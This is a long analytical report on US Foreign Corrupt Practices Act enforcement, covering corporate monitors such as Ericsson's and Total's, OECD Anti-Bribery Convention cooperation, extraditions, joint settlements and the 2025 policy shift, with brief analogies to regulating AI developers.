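Ericsson's monitor had been working for more than a year when the DOJ contacted the company in October 2021 about a breach of its settlement, according to ICIJ's *Ericsson agrees to $206M plea bargain with US in bribery case*. The settlement required Ericsson to disclose everything it knew about the old schemes and to report any new allegation promptly. According to the IRS press release *Ericsson to plead guilty and pay over 206 million dollars* (2023), the company withheld evidence about Djibouti and China and did not promptly report possible violations in Iraq. As a result, prosecutors could not charge certain individuals.

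Ericsson pleaded guilty on 21 March 2023 to the two conspiracy charges that the Department of Justice (DOJ) had deferred in 2019. It paid another $206,728,848 under the plea agreement (DOJ, *United States v. Telefonaktiebolaget LM Ericsson*, 2023), bringing its criminal penalties to $727,379,280. Its 2019 penalty was 1.36 times the base fine of $382.8 million, partly because it received a discount for cooperating. Prosecutors withdrew that discount in 2023, which raised the total to 1.9 times the base fine.

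Ericsson (2022) had already announced in December 2022 that the monitor would stay for a fourth year. He had finished three reports by the time of the plea and then did a further review. He certified the compliance programme in March 2024, and the monitorship ended on 2 June 2024, exactly four years after it began. Ericsson (2024) described its breaches as "non-criminal".

Ericsson's monitor was badly placed to prevent the breach. His job was to test the compliance programme, but the breach concerned what the company told prosecutors, much of it about events he was not supposed to investigate himself. His reports are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether he noticed that anything was missing from those disclosures. A government that relies on a company's disclosures has to check them separately, even when the company has a monitor.

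### A French monitor for Total

Sending a monitor's findings to Washington can be illegal. France's blocking statute, a 1968 law strengthened in 1980, restricts sending commercial information abroad as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through official channels. The restriction became a problem in 2013, when the French oil company Total settled an FCPA case over payments linked to Iranian oil and gas projects. Total paid a $245.2 million penalty to the DOJ and $153 million in profits to the SEC, according to A&O Shearman.

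The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2013) with Total required a monitor who was a French national. As usual, the DOJ chose the monitor from the company's candidates, but the monitor sent work plans and annual reports to a French authority, which could pass them on to the DOJ in accordance with French law. The monitor was also to report any crime through that authority if French law forbade reporting it directly to U.S. authorities. The DOJ still made the final decision in disputes over the work plan and the recommendations.

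The DOJ had used a local monitor before, in its 2008 settlement with Siemens. The approach is practical because a French expert knows what French law allows and can interview French staff in their own language. But Total's agreement did not bind the French authority, which could transmit the monitor's reports but had no duty to do so. Total promised only its best efforts to get them to the DOJ. The DOJ could reasonably accept this because French prosecutors were investigating the same conduct, with American help. A similar arrangement for an AI developer's overseas training run would fail if the host government withheld the findings.

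### Changing policy, 2008 to 2025

In 2008 Craig Morford, then acting deputy attorney general, issued the DOJ's first general guidance on monitors. He told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits against the cost and disruption to the company, and to have a committee vet the candidates, but gave them less help on when a monitor was needed. In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, who headed the Criminal Division, narrowed the practice by telling prosecutors to favour monitors only where there was a "demonstrable need". From 2021 the Biden administration kept much of Benczkowski's framework but dropped the suggestion that monitors should be the exception, as Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) explains. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco confirmed this in a 2022 memo that had prosecutors decide case by case.

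Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, counted 59 monitors in 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Of the 59, 27 were in FCPA cases, which works out at about 40% of the FCPA agreements. For later years, Mondaq's *Building Trust From Day One* counts the monitors imposed by the DOJ's Fraud Section:

| Period | DOJ policy | Use of monitors |
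|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 | Weigh benefits against costs | About a third of agreements |
| 2018–2020 | Only for a "demonstrable need" | Less common, though Ericsson got one |
| 2022 | Case by case, no presumption against | Five from the Fraud Section, two of them in FCPA cases |
| 2023–2024 | The same | None from the Fraud Section |
| 2025 | Narrowed again in May | One from the Fraud Section, not in an FCPA case |

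The memos are a poor guide to practice, since the Fraud Section imposed no monitors in the two years after Monaco's memo. To avoid a monitor, companies may have repaired their compliance programmes before settling. Monitoring work has shrunk greatly since 2010 to 2014, when one chief of the FCPA Unit oversaw 17 monitorships, according to Compliance Week.

The current policy dates from 12 May 2025. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, kept the 2008 guidance and replaced the Criminal Division's later memos. Prosecutors must now consider four things:

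- whether the company might repeat a crime that significantly affects US interests
- whether another regulator, American or foreign, can supervise it well enough
- how good its compliance programme and culture are at the time of the settlement
- whether it has tested its controls and can keep them up to date

Monitors' hourly rates are capped, and the DOJ must approve the estimated cost of each phase before it begins. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors must meet at least twice a year. Galeotti, who led the Criminal Division, said these meetings would help prevent "monitor overreach".

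The DOJ had started ending monitorships before the memo appeared. On 19 March 2025 it ended two at Glencore, a Swiss mining and commodities company convicted in 2022 of bribery and market manipulation. They had 15 months left, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Month in a Minute* (2025). In one of the two cases, prosecutors told the court only that they had assessed the "facts and circumstances" and were using their sole discretion. Nicodemus (2025) suggests that Glencore may have met its targets for improving compliance, but outsiders cannot check this without the monitors' reports. In May the DOJ began reviewing all existing monitorships. It ended some early and left others in place, Compliance Week reported later that year.

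### Evidence on whether monitors work

Gallo and colleagues also tested whether monitors change companies' behaviour. They compared companies that had to hire a monitor with companies that settled without one, before, during and after the monitor's stay. They counted violations ranging from bribery and accounting fraud to environmental and employment offences. Companies with a monitor committed 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was there, but returned to their earlier rate of violations after the monitor left.

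Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random, so companies with monitors might have differed from those without in other ways. The result held when the researchers matched companies on their finances, governance and settlement text. The choice to assign a monitor also depended partly on which administration was in office, which has little to do with the company, so such differences are less of a concern. Environmental inspections did not fall during monitorships, which is evidence against the possibility that regulators leave monitored companies alone.

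The study is weaker evidence about bribery abroad. It counts only the violations that authorities caught, and they catch few foreign bribes. The average company had 46 violations over the period studied, so most were probably routine offences. The study's estimate of 8 to 12 fewer violations per company applies its percentage reduction to all 46, so the number avoided during a three-year monitorship is probably much smaller.

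They attribute the relapse to monitors changing habits only temporarily. They used machine learning to analyse how managers spoke in the unscripted parts of calls with investors, and found that signs of concern for ethics and compliance rose, then faded when the monitor left. The improvement lasted longer when monitors had done similar work before or stayed longer. Given that finding, releasing a company 15 months early is hard to justify unless the monitor has already done the job.

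Cristie Ford and David Hess, two of the first scholars to study monitorships closely, questioned their effectiveness in 2009. In a later paper they still believed monitors could work, but looked for reasons why companies, monitors and regulators might each fall short of expectations.

### Cost, independence and secrecy

Companies object most to the cost of monitors. Gallo and colleagues estimated the direct expense at about 2% of net income. They also found that monitored companies filed fewer patents or earned less from them, and that this effect lasted. Managers may become more cautious, even about legal activities. A monitor can also find more than the company expected. Bristol-Myers Squibb's monitor uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job. This was expensive for the company, but finding violations is not a good reason to oppose monitors.

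The 2025 caps address some of these complaints, but a monitor with a tight budget may cut visits to distant subsidiaries, which are among the costlier parts of a review, though the riskiest payments often happen there. Galeotti's cheaper alternative is to have company leaders certify personally, under penalty of law, that the compliance programme works. Ericsson's case casts some doubt on this approach. The company breached its disclosure duties even though its 2019 agreement required the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify, at the end of the term, that it had met them.

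Critics also doubt that a monitor can be independent of a company that nominated him and pays his fees. The safeguards are fairly strong, however. The DOJ makes the final choice and can remove a monitor who does the job badly, and the ban on later work for the company removes the most obvious reward for leniency. An ordinary auditor has more reason to please the company, which can replace him. Monitors still have some reason to be lenient, because other companies may leave one known for being harsh off their lists of candidates.

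The secrecy of the reports is harder to defend. The DOJ says that they contain business secrets and that publishing them could discourage cooperation or harm investigations. Staff in a foreign office may speak more freely if the report stays private. But shareholders, competitors and the countries where the bribes took place learn almost nothing about what the monitor found. When Ericsson's monitor certified its programme, the public heard about it from Ericsson (2024), whose chairman called the certification "important and independent verification" of its progress. The DOJ could publish a short summary of each final report, without the trade secrets, so that readers could compare it with the company's version.

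## Cooperation with foreign prosecutors

The DOJ could rely on French prosecutors in the Total case, but it had few such partners during the Act's first twenty years. The United States was then the only country that banned its companies from bribing foreign officials, and Germany and Britain let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. German prosecutors had little reason to collect evidence of bribes that German law treated as a business expense.

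According to Brewster, the executive branch limited the cost to American companies by bringing few cases and settling them on easy terms, while Congress and successive presidents pressed other governments for a treaty. The DOJ and the SEC brought 40 cases between 1977 and 1996. They brought 428 in the next twenty years, after other countries had agreed to similar laws.

### What the Convention requires

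Governments signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, and it took effect in February 1999. It was to take effect once five of the ten largest exporters in the OECD had ratified it, provided that those five accounted for at least 60% of the group's exports. No large exporter therefore had to give up bribery alone. Under the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), each member must:

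- make it a crime to offer, promise or give a foreign official an undue advantage, directly or through a go-between, in order to win business
- hold companies liable, with heavy fines of another kind if its law does not recognise corporate crime
- punish foreign bribery about as severely as bribery of its own officials, with prison terms long enough to permit extradition
- forbid companies to hide bribes in false or secret accounts
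- claim jurisdiction over any bribe that takes place even partly on its territory, and over its own nationals abroad if it prosecutes them for other crimes committed there

Like the FCPA, the treaty covers those who pay bribes but not the officials who take them. Article 5 bars governments from letting "considerations of national economic interest", relations with another state or the identity of the suspect influence a case.

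A British case soon showed how hard that rule is to follow. In 2006 Tony Blair's government stopped the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, from investigating alleged payments to Saudi officials by the arms company BAE. The government cited security and the need to keep Saudi Arabia's goodwill. American prosecutors then opened their own investigation, and the SFO began a new one into BAE's dealings in Tanzania. BAE paid $400 million in the United States and $50 million in Britain, but did not plead guilty to bribery in either country. The American charges included false statements about its compliance programme, and the British charge concerned its accounts.

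### Peer review and the enforcement record

The Convention has no court or prosecutor. The OECD Working Group on Bribery, which includes all 46 member states, reviews each country in turn. Reviewers visit the country, question officials, companies and campaigners, and write a public report with recommendations. The country under review cannot veto the report, because the group adopts it by "consensus minus one", according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* web page. If the government does too little afterwards, the group can issue a critical press release or send a high-level delegation.

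A government that can tolerate the embarrassment can ignore much of the Working Group's advice. The Working Group gave Spain 70 recommendations in 2022. Three years later, Spain had fully implemented 15, partially implemented 21, and not addressed the other 34, according to National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025).

Enforcement is just as uneven. By the end of 2024, members had punished at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings and imposed another 201 civil or administrative sanctions, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). Sixteen members had never punished anyone, down from 22 in 2016, according to the OECD Working Group on Bribery's *2016 Data on Enforcement of the Anti-Bribery Convention* (2017). But members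 punished only about 22 people a year from 2022 to 2024, down from about 30 a year before that.

Between 2018 and 2021, the United States concluded 145 foreign bribery cases with penalties, while France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom together concluded 73, according to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, a Texas Law Review article written after the American government changed its FCPA policy in 2025. China and India, whose companies compete for many of the same contracts, are not members of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention.

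### How evidence crosses borders

Prosecutors who need evidence from another country can formally request mutual legal assistance, usually under a treaty. For example, if prosecutors in Washington want the records of a Swiss bank account, they send a request to the authority Switzerland has designated, and Swiss officials check it against Swiss law. If the request passes, the officials obtain the records from the bank and send them to Washington.

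The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention makes it harder for countries to refuse foreign prosecutors' requests for help. Members must help one another promptly and as fully as their laws allow, and they cannot cite bank secrecy to refuse a request in a criminal case. They must also help with non-criminal cases against companies, which matters where a country punishes companies only with administrative fines.

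The Convention's most important change was to dual criminality, the common condition that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Before the Convention, a government could have refused to help with an FCPA case because its own law allowed the bribe. Article 9 requires members to treat the condition as met for any offence within the Convention's scope. The extradition clause treats it as met only for bribery itself, so a suspect wanted only for false accounting could still argue that his conduct was not a crime in the country where he was arrested.

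No comparable treaty requires countries to criminalize breaches of AI safety rules. If one country made it a crime for a developer's staff to skip a required test before a training run and another did not, the second could refuse to extradite them for that reason.

Formal requests are often slow or disappointing even when the law is clear, and American prosecutors normally have only five years to bring a bribery charge and six for an accounting charge. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* describes informal contact between prosecutors who trust each other as more effective. They can tell each other which bank or witness to look for, then formally request only the documents they need for court. The Working Group helps by bringing law enforcement officials together twice a year. It found that by 2016, press releases for more than 40% of American settlements mentioned foreign help, a much higher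 share than ten years earlier.

Prosecutors also have to persuade an American court to admit the evidence they have gathered. In April 2026 a federal judge in Texas acquitted Ramón Rovirosa, whom a jury had convicted of bribing officials of Mexico's state oil company. Prosecutors had shown the jury translated WhatsApp messages without calling the translators as witnesses, and the judge ruled that this violated Rovirosa's right to confront the witnesses against him, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The DOJ has appealed. If it loses, prosecutors may have to produce a translator for every important foreign-language message.

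### Extradition and the case of Jald Jensen

Article 10 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention makes foreign bribery an extraditable offence between members. A member that refuses to extradite someone solely because he is its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors, though the clause does not require them to bring charges.

Jald Jensen avoided arrest for years without any such protection. He was an American sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company in Tulsa, Oklahoma, owned by the German group Lufthansa Technik. Prosecutors accused him and three colleagues of bribing officials in Mexico and Panama to win maintenance work. According to the indictment, $20,000 went in 2007 to the chief mechanic of Panama's civil aviation authority, who had influence over repairs to the president's jet. Some bribes went through a shell company based at a house Jensen owned in California.

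BizJet signed a deferred prosecution agreement in March 2012 and paid $11.8 million. Two of Jensen's colleagues had already pleaded guilty that January. The DOJ announced charges against all four men in April 2013, after keeping Jensen's indictment sealed for more than a year. Police arrested the former chief executive, Bernd Kowalewski, in Amsterdam in March 2014. He agreed in June not to fight extradition (Business Insurance (2014)) and pleaded guilty in July.

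Jensen was living in Puerto Armuelles, a small port in western Panama, where he apparently ran a business. Interpol found him in May 2026, and Panama's border service arrested him. A regional appeals court approved his extradition on 18 May and gave American officials up to 60 days to complete the formalities, according to *El estadounidense capturado en Barú está acusado de otorgar sobornos* in the Panamanian newspaper La Prensa. He was in US custody by September and pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate the FCPA, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

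Prosecutors waited more than thirteen years after announcing the charges against Jensen, but his extradition took about four months. The law was unusually favourable to them. Panama is not a member of the Convention, but the bribed officials were its own, so it had no reason to regard the bribes as lawful, and Jensen was not a Panamanian citizen. The long delay occurred because nobody could find him, or because nobody looked hard enough. Panama has convicted nobody over the bribes.

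Other extraditions depend on relations between the two governments. In 2019, American prosecutors charged Alvaro Pulido Vargas, a Colombian, with laundering the proceeds of Venezuelan bribery. Venezuela detained him in a domestic case in April 2023, and he remained in detention there until he was sent to the United States in October 2026. He is awaiting trial.

### Siemens, Odebrecht and Airbus

Since 2008 the United States and other countries have settled many of the largest bribery cases together. Each government signs its own agreement with the company, and the governments coordinate the investigation, the timing and the division of the money.

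The practice began with Siemens. German police raided the company's Munich headquarters in 2006, and Siemens then reported possible violations to the DOJ and the SEC. German and American authorities shared what they found. Siemens had made more than $805 million in corrupt payments over about a decade, and some executives had bribery budgets in the tens of millions. In December 2008 the company agreed to pay about $800 million in the United States ($450 million to the DOJ and $350 million to the SEC) and roughly the same amount in Germany.

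Siemens and its Argentine subsidiary pleaded guilty only to accounting charges, while its subsidiaries in Bangladesh and Venezuela also admitted conspiring to pay bribes. Avoiding a bribery conviction probably mattered to the parent company, which sells trains and power stations to governments, because a supplier convicted of bribery can lose its public contracts. The combined American and German penalties of $1.6 billion were well below the $2.7 billion that American sentencing guidelines allowed.

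The Brazilian construction company Odebrecht settled with Brazil, Switzerland and the United States in December 2016 for $2.6 billion. Brazil was to receive 80%, and the other two countries 10% each. The American share eventually came to $93 million, less than 4%. Odebrecht and its petrochemical subsidiary Braskem had bribed officials in twelve countries, but only Brazil among them took part in the settlement. Several of the others later pursued Odebrecht themselves, and the DOJ gave the company no credit for what it paid them.

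Airbus, the European aircraft maker, reported its own bribery to the authorities in Britain, France and the United States and settled with all three in January 2020 for about $3.9 billion. American authorities set their penalty at $2.09 billion but credited $1.8 billion of Airbus's payment to France against it and collected $294.5 million. Britain collected about $1.09 billion. Airbus remains exposed to claims from the countries where it paid bribes, such as Ghana, Indonesia and Sri Lanka.

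The OECD's *How countries are joining forces to tackle cross-border corruption* (2026) counts 31 joint settlements between December 2008 and March 2026, in which twelve countries imposed $33.7 billion in penalties and confiscations. About $12.6 billion of this went to countries whose officials had taken the bribes. Nearly 86% of the cases since 2019 included at least one such country. The 86% figure is generous because a settlement counts even if only one of several bribed countries takes part, as with Odebrecht.

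American prosecutors have some reason to be selective about which foreign governments they include in settlements. Money sent to a government whose senior officials took the bribes may end up with the same people, and some countries have no quick legal procedure for settling with a company. Where a government can take part, it may collect far more than it could alone. When the Swiss engineering company ABB settled over bribes at South Africa's state electricity company in 2022, the DOJ credited $157.5 million in payments to South Africa against ABB's $315 million American criminal fine.

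### The policy against piling on

International law does not stop two countries from punishing a company for the same bribe. The Convention only requires members to consult, if one of them asks, about which should prosecute. Kellogg Brown & Root and its former parent, Halliburton, paid American authorities $579 million in settlements for helping to bribe Nigerian officials over a $6 billion gas project. Nigeria then prosecuted both companies and collected another $35 million.

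This risk can deter a company from reporting itself, since admitting misconduct to US authorities may lead to charges in other countries. In 2016 the DOJ began subtracting some foreign penalties from its own. Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, made this official policy in 2018, telling prosecutors to coordinate with other authorities, including foreign ones, and to avoid "piling on" penalties for the same misconduct.

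The case of Keppel Offshore & Marine, a Singaporean shipbuilder that bribed officials at Brazil's state oil company, shows how the credit works. In 2017 the DOJ set the total penalty at $422.2 million. It agreed that half would go to Brazil and a quarter to Singapore, which left $105.6 million for the US Treasury. The company therefore paid roughly the total the DOJ had set, rather than a full penalty to each of the three governments.

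The American share varies greatly, as the figures in *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* show:

| Company and year | Penalty set by US authorities | Kept by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, 2008 | $800 million | $800 million (100%) |
| Odebrecht, 2016 | $2,600 million | $93 million (4%) |
| Keppel, 2017 | $422 million | $106 million (25%) |
| Société Générale, 2018 | $585 million | $293 million (50%) |
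| Airbus, 2020 | $2,092 million | $295 million (14%) |
| Glencore, 2022 | $701 million | $535 million (76%) |
| Gunvor, 2024 | $662 million | $474 million (72%) |

This arrangement did not reduce what Siemens paid Germany, because the two governments each charged about $800 million. The later cases suggest that a foreign government gets more money when it does much of the investigating and the company is based in its country, as was true of both Brazil and France.

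Credit for foreign penalties is also discretionary. The DOJ gives none when it has not been working with the government that imposed them, and it can cap the amount. It agreed to credit Glencore with up to $136.2 million for penalties in Britain, where a court later ordered the company to pay more than $400 million.

### Why the United States seldom defers

American prosecutors share penalties with foreign governments but rarely leave a case to them. They mainly fear that companies would confess to the most lenient government and then use that settlement as protection. Rosenstein warned that the DOJ would "not look kindly" on a company that approached it only after inadequate disclosures elsewhere. Prosecutors expect a company covered by the FCPA to report to American authorities first, or to all the relevant authorities at once.

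Airbus was neither an American company nor listed on an American exchange. It had reported itself, and two capable governments, France and Britain, were already pursuing it. American prosecutors acknowledged that both countries had "compelling equities" in the case but still brought their own charges. The clearest American claim concerned false statements to the US government about arms exports. Prosecutors could reasonably have left punishment for the bribery to Europe, though they may have worried that other governments would then expect to handle their own leading companies alone.

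Competition authorities have gone further and agreed on rules for deferring to each other. After disputes in the 1980s over American cartel cases against European companies, the United States and the European Community agreed in 1991 that either could ask the other to act against conduct on the other's territory. A 1998 agreement added presumptions about when one side should defer. No such rules exist for bribery. The United States has been reluctant to adopt them in large part because other countries have enforced their bribery laws weakly. If it deferred to a government that then dropped the case, as Britain did with BAE, the company would go unpunished.

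The DOJ came closer to deferring in the Balt case. It declined to prosecute partly because of the parallel French settlement, but it still made the company give up its profits.

### A shared regime or an American one

Brewster credits the treaty with making the FCPA a serious law. Once other exporting countries had accepted the principle, American prosecutors could charge foreign companies without provoking those companies' governments, which began to help with evidence. Charging foreign rivals also kept American business from turning against the Act. Seven of the ten largest FCPA penalties in 2017 fell on foreign companies.

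The timing only partly supports the view that the treaty caused the surge in investigations. Brewster cites more than 75 investigations opened in 1998 as evidence of the surge, but one of the sources given is a March 1997 article that already reported at least 75 open cases. Prosecutors may have acted in anticipation of the treaty, since negotiations were well under way, but it cannot have been the only cause. Brewster also attributes some of the later growth to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened the rules on company accounts.

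*The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* reports that most other members of the Convention left enforcement to the United States for about fifteen years. In the Convention's first decade, only ten of 34 members other than the United States completed a case, according to a count by the political scientists Elizabeth Acorn and Michael Allen. A government that prosecuted its own exporters while others did not would put them at a disadvantage, so each preferred to wait. American jurisdiction over foreign companies with shares traded in New York solved that problem, but it also gave Washington power over other countries' largest employers.

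The French company Alstom agreed to plead guilty in the United States on the day its shareholders approved the sale of its power business to General Electric, an American rival. French politicians accused the American government of forcing the sale. Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, said he believed Alstom's chief executive had sold the business to escape prosecution himself. A parliamentary inquiry did not find that the American case had been brought in bad faith, but it highlighted how foreign prosecutions could weaken French companies.

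In 2016 France passed a law, Sapin II, that let its prosecutors settle with companies much as the DOJ does. Large French companies supported it because a settlement in Paris gave them some protection from one in Washington. The first joint case under the law involved Société Générale, the bank that had paid for business from Libyan state institutions. France received half the penalty and took over supervising the bank's compliance. Britain, Brazil, Canada and Singapore have also created ways to settle with companies.

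The article calls the result "coordinated comity". Governments negotiate case by case and accommodate one another's interests, but the United States decides whom to include. The legal scholars Kevin Davis, Guillermo Jorge and Maíra Machado object that this spreads the American model of large corporate fines and leaves other countries little room to try other approaches.

The disagreement is about why other governments enforce their foreign bribery laws. If they have come to value the rule for itself, they will continue without American pressure, but if they act mainly to protect their companies from American prosecution, they will stop once that threat fades. An early study by Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found that countries enforced more after working on a case with the United States. Acorn and Allen, with more data, found no such effect. The joint settlements also support the later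 finding, because the United States took part in all 31, though the OECD's definition did not require it to, and signed about 58% of the individual agreements, according to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases* (2026).

### Foreign enforcement since 2025

The Trump administration paused new FCPA cases in February 2025, and in June it told prosecutors to prioritize bribery that harms American companies. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* argues that this breaches Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention and will discourage cooperation, because foreign prosecutors will not want to supply evidence against their own companies to a government that spares its own. It predicts that joint settlements will decline for the rest of the administration.

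Britain, France and Switzerland responded by forming the International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce. It is meant to make their cooperation more regular, and its members have warned that results will take years. The three are a sensible group because their prosecutors had all worked on joint settlements before, but those prosecutors have never matched the American caseload.

In May 2026 the SFO signed a deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra Electronics, a British defence company that accepted responsibility for failing to prevent bribery over public contracts in Algeria and Oman. Ultra agreed to pay about £15 million. The agreement was the SFO's first since 2022 and followed an investigation of about eight years. Because the investigation began long before the American retreat from enforcement, the agreement is little evidence of whether Britain has stepped in to replace the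 United States. The length of the investigation shows that any resulting increase in British enforcement could take years to appear in the figures.

The European Union adopted an anti-corruption directive in April 2026 that brings member states' definitions of corruption and penalties for it closer together. It covers bribery of private employees as well as officials. Governments have two years to change their laws. The directive could remove some disputes over dual criminality within the EU, but it does not provide more investigators, and several countries with adequate laws have hardly used them. France has gone further with its existing powers. In 2026 its anti-corruption agency fined a company for the first time over a deficient compliance programme, as the Anti-Corruption Portal's *AFA* (2026) reported.

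So far, other governments have kept the enforcement systems they built under American pressure, and some have added to them. There is little evidence that they will use them as heavily. New sanctions against individuals had already slowed before 2025, and the number of open investigations was roughly flat. Cooperation with Washington has not collapsed. Panama handed over Jensen, and French and American prosecutors announced their Balt decisions on the same day.

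An October 2026 case suggests what enforcement might look like with less American involvement. Brazil settled with Koenig & Bauer Banknote Solutions, a Swiss maker of banknote printing technology, over payments made between 2008 and 2011 to win contracts with the Brazilian mint. The company agreed to pay about 69 million reais. It had settled related conduct with the Swiss authorities in 2017, and said it would now ask them to return part of what it had paid. Under the DOJ's policy, prosecutors would have tried to agree on how to divide the penalties before the company paid. Instead, the company has to seek credit from Switzerland nine years after settling there.

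## How enforcement rises and falls with prosecutors' priorities

American prosecutors brought few FCPA cases for two decades, then many, and almost none in 2025. Congress made few changes to the bribery ban after 1998, so changes in the law cannot explain these swings.

### The number of cases

Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) counts the actions the DOJ and the SEC brought in each recent presidential term. Brewster's figures, in the first two rows, cover longer periods, the second of which includes Obama's second term.

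| Period | DOJ and SEC actions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1996 | 40 | 2 |
| 1997–2016 | 428 | 21 |
| 2013–2016 (Obama's second term) | 126 | 32 |
| 2017–2020 (Trump's first term) | 164 | 41 |
| 2021–2024 (Biden) | 96 | 24 |
| 2025 | 8 | 8 |

The increase came late in Brewster's second period. The law firm's earlier updates list five actions in 2004 and 74 in 2010, the highest total for any year.

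Gibson Dunn counts each defendant as a separate action, so the eight actions of 2025 came from only six schemes. It also includes related charges such as money laundering. Two of the eight actions were against a father and son who exported gold from Guyana and faced fraud and money-laundering charges but no FCPA charge. Another was a declination for the insurer Liberty Mutual, whose Indian subsidiary had bribed officials at state-owned banks.

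All eight actions came after the DOJ issued new guidelines in June 2025. At that pace, prosecutors would have brought about 14 in a full year, well below the average under Biden.

Penalties fell even further. Siemens paid American authorities $800 million in 2008, and Ericsson paid about $1.06 billion in 2019. The two companies that settled in 2025, TIGO Guatemala and Liberty Mutual, together paid about $123 million. Balt and Scoular, which settled between March and July 2026, paid about $11 million. A few large cases have always dominated the penalty totals, so one big settlement could reverse this trend. Nobody has announced one.

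### Why the number rose

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention took effect in 1999, yet American prosecutors brought only five FCPA actions in 2004. The treaty may have been necessary for the later increase in enforcement, but something else probably triggered it.

Accounting reform fits the timing better. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and large listed companies first had to assess their internal controls for financial years ending in late 2004. A company that looks closely at a foreign subsidiary's books for the first time may well find a consulting fee that nobody can explain. But accounting reform does not account for every large case, since German police exposed the bribery at Siemens.

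Prosecutors could handle the extra work because companies settled. The DOJ indicted no company under the FCPA between 2010 and October 2025. A company that settles usually pays its own lawyers to collect the evidence, which lets a small team of prosecutors close far more cases than it could take to trial.

Extra staff explain less of the rise in enforcement. The SEC created its specialist FCPA unit in January 2010, when the number of cases was already near its peak, and most of that year's cases had begun long before.

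Until 2025, the president's opinion of the law was also a poor guide to enforcement. In a 2012 television interview, Donald Trump called the FCPA a "horrible law" that put American business at a "huge disadvantage". His first administration nevertheless brought 30% more actions than Obama's second and, by Gibson Dunn's own counts, 71% more than Biden's, although the firm puts the latter gap at more than 90%.

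The number of FCPA enforcement actions in any year largely reflects decisions that prosecutors made several years earlier, often under another president, because cases take years to resolve. For example, TIGO Guatemala's parent company first reported the bribes in 2015, the DOJ closed the case in 2018 and reopened it in 2020, and the company settled in 2025. Trump's second administration avoided this delay by reviewing investigations that were already open.

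### The order of February 2025

On 10 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14209, which told the DOJ to pause FCPA investigations and prosecutions while the attorney general reviewed them and wrote new guidelines. She had 180 days, which she could extend by another 180. The order said that prosecutors had "stretched" the Act "beyond proper bounds". An accompanying fact sheet argued that the Act hurts American companies by barring them from "practices common among international competitors".

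Business groups made the same complaint in the 1970s, when it was stronger because no other country had such a law. Prosecutors now charge foreign companies too, so a general pause in enforcement also helps American companies' rivals. The complaint still has some force where those rivals are Chinese or Indian, since neither country has joined the Convention.

The order did not make bribery legal. Only Congress can repeal the Act, and a bribe remained a crime in most of the countries where a company might pay one. But a president could halt most enforcement by executive order, because the DOJ brings all the criminal cases. If an AI law left enforcement to one department, a president could pause it in the same way.

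### The guidelines of June 2025

Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general and now attorney general, issued the guidelines on 9 June, about two months early. Prosecutors must consider whether the alleged bribery:

- has links to a drug cartel or another transnational criminal organisation, for example through a shared money launderer
- caused economic harm to identifiable American companies or people who competed honestly
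- threatens national security by involving defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure
- shows strong signs of corrupt intent by particular individuals

Prosecutors should also consider whether a foreign authority is willing and able to prosecute the same conduct. The list of factors is not exhaustive, and none decides a case alone. Galeotti, who led the Criminal Division, said corruption that does not affect American interests "should be left to our foreign counterparts".

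Prosecutors can justify almost any case under the fourth factor, since they must already prove corrupt intent to convict anyone of bribery. The cartel factor has had a more visible effect. In TIGO Guatemala's case, prosecutors alleged that the banker who supplied cash for the bribes got some of it from drug traffickers. When they charged Ramón Rovirosa over bribes at Mexico's state oil company, they said in a press release and a court motion, but not in the indictment, that he had ties to cartel members.

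Enforcement has also shifted geographically. Most of the new bribery schemes that prosecutors have charged since June 2025 involve Latin America, especially Mexico. Liberty Mutual's bribes in India and Balt's in France are exceptions, but both companies reported the bribes themselves.

### What the DOJ dropped and what it kept

After the guidelines appeared, DOJ lawyers called defence lawyers to say whether each investigation would continue. Gibson Dunn, which represents companies in such cases, says that the callers gave no detailed reasons and that many investigations ended. The DOJ has not published how many. It also released several companies early from monitors or settlement terms.

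Cases already in court left more of a record. Gordon Coburn and Steven Schwartz, the former president and chief legal officer of the technology company Cognizant, were due to stand trial in New Jersey in March 2025. Prosecutors accused them of authorising a $2 million payment to an Indian official to obtain building permits. The DOJ reviewed the case under the order and told the judge it would go to trial. The new acting US attorney in New Jersey then asked for 180 days to conduct his own review, and the judge gave him 30. The acting US attorney left to become an ambassador, and on 1 April his successor, Alina Habba, moved to dismiss the charges. The judge agreed two days later. In July the SEC dropped its parallel lawsuit "as a policy matter".

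Charles Hunter Hobson, a former vice president of the American mining company Corsa Coal, tried the same approach. Prosecutors had charged him with bribing Egyptian officials to win more than $143 million in coal contracts. In December 2025 he asked for time for the DOJ to reconsider his case, arguing that it closely resembled Coburn's. The DOJ "strenuously" objected, the judge refused, and a Pennsylvania jury convicted him in February 2026.

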